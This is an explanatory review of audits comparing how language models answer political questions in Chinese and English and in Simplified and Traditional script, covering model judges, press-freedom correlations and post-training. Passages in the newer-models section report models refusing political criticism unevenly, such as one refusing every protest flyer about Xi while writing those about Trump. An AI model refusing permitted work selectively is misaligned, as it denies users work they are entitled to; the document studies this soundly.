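
An answer can be more favourable without being less accurate. One of the questions was whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". Suppose a model answers in English that it largely is, because the full congress has never voted down a bill. Suppose it answers in Chinese that the constitution makes the congress the highest organ of state power, and that its members discuss laws before they vote. Everything in the Chinese answer is true, but it is more favourable because it leaves out the voting record and describes the congress in the state's own terms.

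A judge would choose the second answer, and a fact-checker would find no error in it. Other favourable answers are false, such as the further-trained Llama model's answer that China's local elections have a multi-party system. The audit counts both kinds the same way. To separate them, researchers would have to check each answer against a list of facts and record its omissions as well as its errors.

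A gap between the Chinese and English answers could arise because the Chinese answers are too favourable to the government, because the English answers are too harsh, or both. Waight and colleagues consider English a reasonable baseline because it dominates the training data and because models appear to use it internally as a bridge between languages. The English answers may therefore help estimate how a model would answer with less influence from Chinese text, though they are not necessarily correct.

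The models have no single typical English answer. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl et al., 2026) compared how models assess political figures and found that ideology varies among models built in the United States, with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite extremes. The same Chinese answer could therefore look more or less favourable depending on which model's English answer it is compared with.

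### What model judges chose

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the team used model judges for a larger audit in March and May 2024. They asked 828 questions about China, Russia, North Korea, Germany, Britain and the United States. They also used the 144 questions about China in the Llama experiment. Claude 3 Opus judged the two Claude models and GPT-4o judged the two GPT models. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each language.

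| Model | Chinese-prompted answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The result for GPT-3.5 is close to the 75.3% from the human judges, although the two audits used somewhat different questions. The gap was wider in the more capable model from each company. Waight and colleagues link this to model size, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the models in each pair probably differ in more than size.

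For Russia and North Korea, the judges chose the Chinese-prompted answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the country and model. The team calls this spillover. The lowest rates are barely distinguishable from chance, but several models showed a substantial preference. There was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States, so asking in Chinese does not make a model more favourable to governments in general.

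### How reliable are the model judges?

A model judge can make mistakes, and it may share a slant with the model it is judging. GPT-4o judged its own answers. To check whether this distorted the results, the team had three research assistants label a random sample of pairs and treated their majority vote as correct. The team then adjusted the results using design-based supervised learning.

Count a choice of the Chinese-prompted answer as 1 and a choice of the English-prompted answer as 0. In simplified form, the method gives each pair that the humans labelled a new value:

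corrected value = judge's choice + (humans' choice − judge's choice) ÷ chance that the pair was picked for labelling

Pairs without a human label keep the judge's choice, and the corrected rate is the average of all the values. For example, suppose a judge picks the Chinese-prompted answer in 840 of 1,000 pairs, and humans label 100 pairs chosen at random. The humans overrule the judge five times in favour of the English-prompted answer and once in favour of the Chinese-prompted one. That is a net change of −4 in 100 pairs, or about −40 in 1,000, so the corrected rate is 80% instead of 84%.

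The corrected results were close to the original ones, so judge error explains little of the gap for China. The check is weaker for other countries because the team deliberately labelled more pairs about China and therefore combined the rest into a single group. The correction doesn't show whether the judges were right about Russia or North Korea in particular.

It also assumes that the human majority is right. If the assistants and the model judges both treat official vocabulary as a sign of praise, comparing them will not reveal the mistake. Using a different judge is another partial check. In the team's later study of 37 countries, the Claude models' results were similar whether Opus or GPT-4o was the judge.

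### Questions from real users

Few people ask a chatbot to complete a sentence like "my opinion on China's central bank is", so for their fifth study Waight and colleagues looked at real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected the conversations by offering free access to the models in exchange for permission to keep the chats.

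The collection includes 122,958 conversations in Chinese. The team found 21,557 that contained keywords such as "China", "economy" or a leader's name, and read a random sample of 1,003. Only 98 of these were about Chinese politics, which suggests a total of about 2,100 such conversations, or 1.7% of those in Chinese. That is probably an underestimate, since people can discuss politics without using the keywords. The 21,557 conversations came from only 5,723 people, so a fairly small number of heavy users may also have affected the results.

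| What the user wanted | Conversations (of 98) |
|---|---|
| New text, such as a school essay or a document for work | 46 |
| An answer, either information or an opinion | 29 |
| Proofreading or revision | 11 |
| Translation | 4 |
| Summary or analysis | 3 |
| A role for the chatbot to play | 1 |
| Unclear | 4 |

Some of the 29 people who wanted an answer asked open questions, such as how to evaluate Li Keqiang, a former premier. Others asked questions that assumed a favourable view. One asked why Chongqing is the safest city in China, and another used the Party's own language to ask about the significance of advancing the nation's "great rejuvenation" through Chinese-style modernisation. Translating such a question into English keeps its premise, so the Chinese and English answers may both start from the official view.

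The team then repeated the audit with 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favourable to the Chinese subjects when prompted in Chinese. For the WildChat prompts, *State Media Influences LLM Responses* gives rates of nearly 75% for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68% for GPT-4o.

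The rate for GPT-4o is well below the 84% from the researchers' own questions, while Claude 3 Sonnet's is slightly higher. Questions designed to draw out political opinions may therefore exaggerate the difference some users see. Requests for essays might reduce the difference, because a model asked to praise a policy tends to do so in either language.

Lim and Röttger, in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested something closer to this common use. They asked four models, two from American developers and two from Chinese ones, for writing help on 60 issues taken from American and Chinese media. They classified each response as positive, neutral or negative about the issue. Because each response has its own label, a researcher can see whether a gap between the languages comes from a positive Chinese text or a negative English one.

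### Newer models

The team repeated this audit in 2026 as well because, as they explained in Good Authority, the *Nature* paper had spent almost a year and a half in review. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine newer models, the same ones as the memorization test except Qwen3-Max. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

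This time six models judged every pair, and the score is the average share of judges that preferred the Chinese-prompted answer. Four of the judges were also being tested, but a panel depends less on any one model's slant. Allowing for the similarity between questions widened the margins of error by about 30% but did not change the conclusions.

The rerun also dropped any question that the model refused in either language. Under the original rules, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the 828 questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%, so their scores are based on roughly 630 and 640 questions.

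Dropping refusals prevents a polite refusal from counting as criticism, but it also removes evidence, because a model that declines to criticise a government may be protecting it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, comparing countries rather than languages. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and fulfilled all five requests for one about Donald Trump.

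Messing reports that newer models tend to be more positive about China in Chinese than the older ones were. Because the method also changed, this trend is harder to judge than the gap between Chinese and English within each model. For example, if a model refuses more often in Chinese, the original rules would lower its Chinese score, but the new ones would not. Asking the 2024 and 2026 models the same questions, with the same judges and the same treatment of refusals, would show how much the models themselves have changed.

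A small gap between the two languages can also be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 59% on questions about China because its English answers were already very favourable. They described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official term, and the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

*Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, deals with this by putting all nine models on one scale. It treats each model in each language as a separate player, which makes 18 players, and uses the Bradley–Terry method, a way to rank players from the results of their matches:

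chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A player wins a match when the judge finds its answer more favourable to China. The team estimated the strengths that best fit all the results, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages. Its odds of beating an average model were about 40 to 1, which means it would win about 98% of their matches.

The ranking has two weaknesses. Each model was compared directly with only two of the other eight, so its position relative to the remaining six had to be inferred from chains of comparisons. And one of the two judges, DeepSeek V3.2, is an earlier model from the same company as the top-ranked model. The ranking is still consistent with an earlier comparison, in which Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions.

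### Other Chinese–English audits

Zhou and Zhang (2024) asked GPT models the same questions about American and Chinese political issues in English and Simplified Chinese. The English and Chinese answers were inconsistent significantly more often on Chinese issues than on American ones, in both content and sentiment. Inconsistency is a broader measure than favourability, since two answers can give different facts without either being more positive.

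*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed a problem that the other audits could have missed. Models tend to agree with users, and a model that agrees more readily in Chinese will appear to favour China when a yes is favourable to China.

The team therefore presented each statement together with its reverse. A model might be asked whether China is a more responsible power than the United States, and then whether the United States is more responsible than China. Agreeing with the first statement scores +1 and agreeing with the second scores −1, so a model that agrees with both scores 0. A model that agrees with the first and rejects the second scores +2. Across 19,712 responses, all 11 models, including those built in the United States, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English.

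The questions from the *Nature* paper are not balanced in this way. Of the 144 about China in the model-judged audit, about 66 are worded so that "yes" is the favourable answer, such as whether the courts are fair, and about 36 so that "yes" is unfavourable, such as whether Xi is a dictator. The rest are open. If a model always agreed in Chinese and always disagreed in English, and the open questions split evenly, its Chinese-prompted answer would be judged more favourable about 60% of the time. All four models in the table exceeded that, so a tendency to agree cannot fully explain the results. It is even less of a problem for the human-judged audit, where unfavourable wordings slightly outnumber favourable ones.

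The audits disagree about how much language matters compared with where a model was built. Guey and colleagues found that the developer's country, the language of the question and the issue had nearly equal effects. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the differences between languages were smaller than those between models from China and those from elsewhere.

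The two teams' findings probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Guey and colleagues scored which side a model's answers took, while Pan and Xu mainly measured whether a model answered and how long and accurate its answers were. Chinese rules give developers in China a strong reason to make a model refuse certain questions in any language. A model built outside China may answer nearly all the same questions and still give a more favourable account in Chinese, and counting refusals would not detect that difference.

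## Do Simplified and Traditional Chinese prompts get different answers?

Models built outside China often answer the same Chinese question differently when it is written in Simplified rather than Traditional characters. The difference can be very large on questions about Taiwan's status. On other sensitive subjects the evidence is weaker, because answers about ordinary nouns sometimes differ between the scripts too.

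Audits that compare Chinese with English must translate each question, which can change its meaning, and models learn from far more English than Chinese. Comparing the two Chinese scripts is better controlled, because a question such as "Tell me about Taiwan" (告诉我关于台湾的事 in Simplified, 告訴我關於台灣的事 in Traditional) means the same in both. If a model learned Simplified Chinese mostly from mainland pages and Traditional Chinese mostly from pages written in Taiwan and Hong Kong, its answers in each script may resemble the pages it learned that script from.

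Ahmed and Knockel proposed this test in 2024. They had first planned to measure how replacing one word changed the probability of a sentence in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI stopped releasing the figures they needed, so they designed a test that uses only a model's answers. On a few trial questions, the Simplified answers tended to omit or play down the Party's human rights record, while the Traditional ones were more critical.

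### The prompts and the measures

For the full study, Ahmed and colleagues tested seven models between November 2024 and January 2025. Every prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The sensitive subjects were 582 keywords from lists that Chinese platforms use to block content, 500 names from a US government commission's database of Chinese political prisoners, and 65 subjects the team chose from politics, religion and American public life. The controls were 491 random nouns with no obvious political meaning. The team gave each model every prompt ten times in each script.

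Google Translate produced the Simplified and Traditional versions. The nouns and the 65 chosen subjects were translated from English to Traditional and then to Simplified, because some Simplified characters stand for more than one Traditional character. For example, 发 can stand for either 發 ("send out") or 髮 ("hair"), so converting from Simplified to Traditional can introduce mistakes.

One pair of ChatGPT answers shows the kind of difference they were looking for. Asked in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, ChatGPT described their language, farming, music and festivals, and ended with a sentence about "some tense relations" with the Han majority. Asked in Traditional characters, it wrote about surveillance, camps, forced assimilation and genocide. A single pair proves little, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time,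 so the team compared the full sets of answers on four measures:

- Refusals, which they found by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A difference in either direction counted as possible evidence of censorship bias.
- Sentiment. A small language model gave each answer a positive, a negative and a neutral score, and the team added the positive and negative scores to get an "opinion" score. Lower opinion scores in Simplified counted as evidence.
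- The share of answers that CensorshipDetector, their classifier for sanitized text, labelled as censored. A higher share in Simplified counted.
- Embeddings trained on the answers themselves. Weaker associations in Simplified between the subjects and 140 positive and negative adjectives counted.

The opinion score measures how strongly an answer is worded, not which side it takes. An answer that glorifies the Party and one that condemns it could both score 0.95. If a model gave criticism in Traditional and equally strong praise in Simplified, the score would not show the difference.

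### Results with Chinese prompts

The team ran 28 tests, one for each of seven models on each of four measures. They counted a result as evidence of censorship bias if p was below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear less than one time in twenty if script had no effect. Seventeen of the tests met this standard, including at least one for every model. An asterisk in the table means that the control nouns also produced a significant difference on that measure.

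| Model | Refusals | Sentiment | CensorshipDetector | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes, more in Simplified | Yes* | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o Mini | Yes, more in Traditional | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes, more in Traditional | Yes* | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes, more in Simplified | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 | No | No | Yes* | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, more in Traditional | Yes | No | Yes* |
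| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes*, more in Traditional | No | No | Yes* |

Ahmed and colleagues recommend smaller models to users who want to avoid censorship bias. The table supports this only for OpenAI, whose smaller model has two positive results, while GPT-4o has four. Google's and Anthropic's smaller models each have one more positive result than the same company's larger model.

The sentiment scores for particular groups of subjects are closer to the favourability that other audits measured. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive and less negative in Simplified about subjects that support the government, such as Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, and more positive in Traditional about dissidents. One would expect this pattern if mainland text had shaped the Simplified answers, but the paper reports no significance tests for these groups.

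### How strong is the evidence?

The main reason for caution is that the control nouns also produced significant differences in 8 of the 28 tests, when chance alone should produce one or two. Something other than censorship must therefore make answers differ between the scripts. Six of the 17 positive results have a significant control on the same measure. Excluding these leaves 11, none of them from Llama 3.2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

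Ahmed and colleagues reply that the sensitive subjects produced far more evidence than the controls, which favours censorship as the explanation. This is a reasonable argument, but counting significant results is a crude way to make it. There were less than half as many control nouns as sensitive subjects, so a difference of the same size was less likely to reach significance among them. A significant control also doesn't rule out an additional effect on sensitive subjects. It would be better to subtract one gap from the other:

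effect of sensitivity = script gap on sensitive subjects − script gap on control nouns

Suppose the classifier flags 40% of Simplified answers and 30% of Traditional ones on sensitive subjects, and 25% and 20% on the nouns. The gap is 10 points on sensitive subjects and 5 points on the nouns, so only 5 of the 10 points are specific to sensitive subjects. The published results do not include this calculation.

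Refusals are the weakest of the four measures. Overall, the models refused less often in Simplified, the script of the censored region, with 7,850 refusals compared with 9,835 in Traditional. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the gap, with 2,665 refusals in Simplified and 4,392 in Traditional. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more in Simplified.

The team counted differences in both directions because either might show that a developer had given a model different safety training in each script. Such a difference would come from the developer's choices, not from censored training text. Sexual subjects, which make up 149 of the 582 keywords, caused more refusals than any other category. Excluding the three remaining results in which a model refused more in Traditional leaves 8 of the 11 positive results, spread over five models.

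The classifier, CensorshipDetector, labelled almost none of the two Claude models' Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of their Traditional ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The summary lists this as "no evidence" because the team tested only for a higher share in Simplified. The control nouns also showed no evidence of a higher Simplified share for either model. If Claude's Traditional answers about these ordinary nouns were also labelled censored more often than its Simplified ones, the classifier is probably reacting to some feature of Claude's style.

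The team did not correct for running many tests. They argue that a correction matters little when most of the tests are significant, and they published every p-value so others could apply one. The strict Bonferroni method divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, 28, which gives about 0.0018. Thirteen of the 17 results fall below that threshold, so the lack of a correction is a fairly small problem.

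Repeated answers to the same prompt may be a bigger problem. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the p-value for refusals is below 10⁻¹³⁴, which implies that the test treated the ten answers to each prompt as independent. A model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again, so ten answers to one prompt provide less information than answers to ten different prompts. The largest differences would probably remain significant after a correction for this, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result for refusals, with a p-value of 0.041, might not.

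### Asking in English for an answer in Chinese

The difference could come from the script of the prompt or the script of the answer. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues also wrote the prompts in English and told the models to answer in Simplified or Traditional Chinese. They concluded that this reduced the difference for most models but did not remove it.

Total refusals fell by about half, and the gap between the scripts shrank from 1,985 refusals to 269. None of the seven models still showed bias on the embeddings measure, and the number that showed it on CensorshipDetector fell from four to three. But the number that gave significantly less opinionated answers in Simplified rose from four to six. Overall, 15 of the 28 tests were positive, compared with 17 for Chinese prompts.

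This result is considerably weaker because 13 of the 28 control tests were also significant. One of the 15 positive results, for refusals by Llama 3.2, is also doubtful. Its p-value is about 10⁻⁹², but the team reports nearly equal numbers of refusals, 178 and 161. The test may have included answers that ignored the instruction to write in Chinese. Llama gave 975 such answers when asked for Traditional and 22 when asked for Simplified. Many of these were in pinyin, which spells Chinese in Latin letters.

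The script of the answer may still have an effect of its own. Each token a model generates depends partly on those it has already written, so after a sentence in Simplified characters, the rest of the answer is more likely to resemble the Simplified pages in the model's training data.

### Script differences outside politics

Simplified and Traditional Chinese prompts can get different answers even without any political content. *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows this using everyday vocabulary and personal names. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, three models from mainland Chinese companies, and two designed for Traditional Chinese.

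One task used 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, such as the computer mouse (鼠标 on the mainland, 滑鼠 in Taiwan). The team gave each model a definition in one script and asked for the word, 15 times per definition. Ten of the 11 models were right significantly more often in Simplified. The exception was Breeze, one of the two designed for Traditional Chinese.

Many of the mistakes in answers to Traditional prompts were mainland words. Lyu and colleagues counted a term as misaligned if a model gave the other region's word at least three times in 15. On average, 37.5 of the 110 terms were misaligned in Traditional and only 4.4 in Simplified. GPT-4o identified the objects from their definitions about equally well in both scripts, but in Traditional it often gave the mainland word for the right object.

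The amount of training text is a likely cause. In nine public text collections, the misaligned terms appeared more often in their mainland form than in their Taiwanese form. Even in collections of mostly Traditional text, the Taiwanese forms of these terms were relatively scarce.

The other task was a mock hiring decision. Each model saw ten names popular in mainland China, written in Simplified, and ten popular in Taiwan, written in Traditional, and had to choose the person who seemed best qualified. Whatever the language of the prompt, most models chose Taiwanese names more than half the time, the opposite of what a general preference for mainland text would have produced.

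Lyu and colleagues found that neither the popularity of the names nor their gender fully explained this. Part of the cause was a preference for particular characters. When two models gave reasons for their choices, they used words such as "talented" more often for Taiwanese names. They often praised the characters 俊 and 宇 in this way, and neither character occurred in any of the mainland names.

The team then used three names popular in both places, each written in both scripts, so that script was the only difference. Most models preferred the Simplified versions, so their earlier preference for Traditional-script names came largely from the names themselves. However, three names are a very small sample, and all three are usually women's names.

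Tokenization may also contribute. For most models, the same name took more tokens in Traditional than in Simplified, and the team suggests that splitting a name into more pieces may distort its meaning. They counted tokens but did not train models with different tokenizers, so they could not separate this effect from the effect of having less Traditional training text.

Both causes could help explain why the control nouns in the study by Ahmed and colleagues produced differences. Their classifier might have responded to regional vocabulary as well as signs of censorship. They converted the Traditional answers to Simplified characters before analysing them, but converting 滑鼠 character by character leaves the Taiwanese word in place.

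The vocabulary results also suggest that comparing scripts can underestimate the influence of mainland text. A model that uses mainland words in Traditional Chinese may also repeat mainland political claims in that script. In the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues, training on state news in Simplified Chinese also made answers in Traditional Chinese more favourable to China. If state text makes answers in both scripts more favourable to China, the gap between them reflects only part of its effect.

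### A newer test on Taiwan

No published study appears to have repeated the whole seven-model test on models from 2026. But *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared the scripts more strictly on one open American model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Software converted each prompt one character at a time, so the vocabulary stayed the same.

Ko wrote or borrowed pairs of opposing statements. In each pair about Taiwan, one statement fits the position of Taiwan's government and the other fits Beijing's. Ko asked the model whether each statement was true and recorded the probability that its answer would begin with "yes". The score for a pair was:

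score = probability of "yes" to Taiwan's side − probability of "yes" to Beijing's side

A model scores +1 if it always agrees with Taiwan's side and rejects Beijing's, and −1 if it does the reverse. As in the test by Guey and colleagues, a model that agrees with every statement scores 0. For the 1989 protests, one statement in each pair fits the documented record and the other fits the official account. The controls are pairs of true and false statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

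| Subject | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (16 pairs) | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| The 1989 protests (3 pairs) | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 |
| Other countries (3 pairs) | +0.96 | +0.94 | +0.99 |

For the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified Chinese and 0.06 in Traditional. The scores for other countries were almost the same in both scripts, so the difference doesn't come from a general weakness in Simplified Chinese. A general tokenization effect is also unlikely to explain it, though tokenization could still affect particular words.

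On Taiwan, the average score for Simplified prompts is far below the Traditional and English averages, which are almost identical. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also used all three versions, asking DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news.

Ko also replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", and the probability fell from 0.91 to 0.23. Ko suggests that official Chinese text constantly repeats that Taiwan is part of China but has little reason to say the same of the Republic of China, which Beijing considers defunct. The model may have learned a fixed statement about "Taiwan" that it applies less readily to the other name. Across all 16 pairs, however, the gap between the scripts fell only from 0.53 to 0.49.

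Ko also checked whether text in the two scripts is framed differently. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese pages from FineWeb-2, 85% were in Simplified. Among pages that mentioned Taiwan, 14.5% of the Simplified ones and 3.9% of the Traditional ones used terms typical of Beijing's position, such as "Taiwan authorities" for the island's government. Terms that treat Taiwan as having its own state institutions appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified pages and 11.4% of the Traditional ones. Most of these pages used neither kind of term, and a count of terms doesn't show what a page argues, but script is a useful clue to how a page frames Taiwan.

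Tests of other models also suggest that the choice of script affects answers. Ko's earlier study, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), used only Traditional Chinese and English, but predicted that Simplified prompts would bring answers closer to Beijing's position. Ko reports that Hsiao (2026) found this shift in commercial models after converting the same statements from Traditional to Simplified. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese model that Ko also tested, scored −0.07 on Taiwan in Traditional and −0.36 in Simplified. Its gap is smaller than Bolt's partly because it already leaned slightly towards Beijing in Traditional.

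Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, defined Taiwan's side by its constitution and how it is governed in practice. Readers may dispute that choice for some pairs, but it cannot explain why the same statement gets different answers in the two scripts. It is less clear how far the result for Bolt extends, because Ko tested a heavily compressed version of the model and writers in the two scripts disagree unusually sharply about Taiwan. The gap for the 1989 protests was much smaller and was measured on only three pairs. NVIDIA also used some text generated by Chinese models in post-training, so the difference may not come entirely from web pages.

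## Is state control of the text the cause of these differences?

State control of Chinese text is probably one cause of the more favourable answers in Chinese, but nobody has isolated its effect in a commercial model. Besides the Llama experiment, the best evidence is a comparison of 37 other countries, in which answers in a country's own language tended to favour that country more where the press was less free. Several simple alternatives cannot explain that pattern. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from post-training, or from opinions that people would have held without state pressure.

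### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| State control of the text | More favourable answers in the local language where the press is less free, mainly about that country |
| People everywhere write kindly about their own country | The same gap in countries with a free press |
| English text is harsh about unfree countries | A smaller gap, or none, when another language replaces English |
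| Post-training is weaker or different in Chinese | Little or no gap in a model that has had only pretraining |
| Translation changes the tone | A gap on questions about any country |
| The language has little training text | A similar gap in all small languages |
| Newer corpora contain text written by Chinese chatbots | No gap in models trained before those chatbots existed |

Several of these causes could operate at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

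### A comparison of 37 countries

In the last of their six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for the Chinese pattern in other countries. They chose countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live. Most Turkmen text, for example, should reflect conditions in Turkmenistan, whereas Spanish and Arabic text comes from many countries. They also required that the language appear in Common Crawl and that GPT-4o be able to translate it reliably.

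They measured press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles, and averaged the scores for 2022 and 2023. Higher scores mean a freer press.

| Category | Score | Countries in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85–100 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | 70–85 | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
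| Problematic | 55–70 | Sixteen countries, including Brazil, Hungary, Japan and Ukraine |
| Difficult | 40–55 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | Below 40 | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye, Vietnam |

In January and February 2025, the team put 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. They adapted the questions from the Chinese–English audit and asked each one in the local language and in English. They then used a language model to judge which answer was more favourable to the country.

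With all four models, the local-language answer was more often the more favourable one in countries with a less free press. In countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the local language. The team suggests that competing news outlets in free countries may print more negative news because readers want it.

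The pattern was clear for questions about countries and their institutions but much weaker for questions about leaders. The team thinks this is because Claude avoids judging political figures. The choice of leaders may also matter, because GPT-4o usually named two from the government and two from the opposition. State-controlled text should make answers more favourable to the government's leaders and less favourable to its opponents, so averaging the two groups could hide an effect. The published results do not separate the groups. Separating them would be a useful test, because a general tendency to flatter local politicians should benefit both.

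### Placebo countries and other reference languages

The team also asked 30 questions in each language about the United States and China, as a placebo test. If models simply gave kinder answers in some languages, they should do so about these two countries as well. The relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, but answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries than in English. Media in those countries may treat China more kindly, but the test included only 14 questions about China per language.

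The pattern could also have come from the English answers. English text about Turkmenistan may be mostly critical foreign reporting, which would make English answers harsh and Turkmen ones look favourable by comparison. To test this, the team repeated the study on a random 30% of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese. The results held in every case except Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

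The Spanish check is weaker than it looks, because Spanish text about Turkmenistan also comes mostly from outsiders. Chinese is a harder test because Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments. That should make Chinese answers about such countries more favorable than English ones and shrink the gap, but the pattern still held for three of the four models.

Two referees for *Nature* asked for other measures of media control. The team added five from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates political systems, and found much the same pattern. The relationship was weaker for a government's technical capacity to censor the internet, which makes sense because a government may be able to block websites but choose not to. Haiti, by contrast, has little capacity to censor but limited media freedom.

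### The 2026 rerun

The team later repeated the study with the nine newer models from their Chinese–English rerun, adding China as a reference point for a total of 38 countries. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, describes the method. The pattern remained, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Good Authority shows the same trend for GPT-5.5 alone.

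As in the Chinese–English rerun, the team dropped questions that a model refused in either language. This removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. Six models judged most of the answers, but a single model judged those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The dropped questions and the difference in judging are unlikely to have created such a strong relationship with press freedom.

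### Why this is a correlation

These countries differ in many ways besides press freedom. The six freest are all Nordic or Baltic states. The ten in the two lowest categories are mostly poorer and less democratic, and foreign journalists may write about them differently. Any of these differences could affect the answers.

The large number of questions does not solve this problem, because the study still covers only 37 countries. Asking 1,000 more questions about Vietnam would only measure the gap for Vietnam more precisely. The team did check that the differences between categories hold when the margins of error account for similar answers within a country.

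### Do people simply like their own country?

Ordinary patriotism cannot explain the whole pattern. If writers everywhere favoured their own country, answers about Denmark should be more favourable in Danish than in English. But answers about the freest countries were, on average, no more favourable in the local language than in English.

A narrower version of this explanation is harder to dismiss. People in China may approve of their government because of economic growth, for example, and would say so even if the press were free. The Llama experiment is consistent with some such effect, because training on Chinese web pages with little or no state wording still made the model more favourable to China. But those pages had probably passed through censorship, and schools and news media had shaped the views of many of their writers. Waight and colleagues describe their main task as separating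 state intervention from the general sentiment of Chinese text. They have done this only in part, by showing that scripted news has a stronger effect than unscripted news. No study has trained models on mainland writing known to be free of state pressure, and such text would be hard to find.

### Does the difference come from post-training?

The most direct challenge comes from *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), which examines seven open models from laboratories in the United States, France and China. It compares each pretrained model with the chat version its developer made from it, using multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese. The study concludes that geopolitical bias enters during post-training and that the language of the prompt can amplify it.

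This conflicts with the view that models absorb most of their political slant from web text. It also fits poorly with the work by Ceron and colleagues described earlier, in which models' positions on policy issues already matched their training documents before post-training. But the two studies covered different subjects, and Ceron's team studied models trained mainly on English.

Multiple-choice questions are also difficult for a model that has not yet been trained to answer questions. If it picks options nearly at random, it will look neutral whatever it has learned, and post-training could then reveal a slant that was already there. A better test would compare open-ended answers from before and after post-training, since the audits of commercial models used written answers.

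The amplifying effect of language may come from the pretraining text or from post-training. If a developer post-trains a model the same way in every language, something else must make the answers differ, and the pretraining text is an obvious candidate. If the developer uses different examples or different human raters in Chinese, post-training could produce the difference by itself. Developers outside China have not published enough about their methods to show which is true.

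Weak post-training in smaller languages is a less convincing explanation. Developers probably do less post-training in Estonian or Lithuanian than in English, yet Estonia and Lithuania are among the countries with no favourable gap. Weak post-training might still leave more of the training text's slant in place, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

In their reply to a referee, Waight and colleagues argue that post-training should work against state influence. They suspect that developers teach models values that are generally unsupportive of authoritarian governments, and they cite research in which training a model to avoid toxic language carried over to other languages. If they are right, the gap remains despite post-training. Their argument is plausible, but they did not compare commercial models before and after post-training, which only the developers could do.

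### Translation, scarce text and Chinese chatbots

Translation probably explains little of the gap. GPT-4o translated all the questions and answers in the 37-country study, and if it had softened criticism in a particular language, the answers about the United States should have been kinder in that language too. The judges also read every pair in both languages. The GPT results were much the same either way, while the Claude results were somewhat weaker when the judge read the local language. The team chose the languages by translating 108 questions into each one and back and measuring how much of the meaning survived, but such a score can miss changes in tone. Comparisons of Simplified and Traditional Chinese avoid most of the translation problem, and they also show differences on Taiwan.

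Scarce training text does not fully explain the differences either. Icelandic, Latvian and Estonian have far fewer speakers than Hindi, Vietnamese or Turkish, but the gap varied with press freedom rather than with the number of speakers. Scarcity may make state control more effective. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little training text and few speakers abroad.

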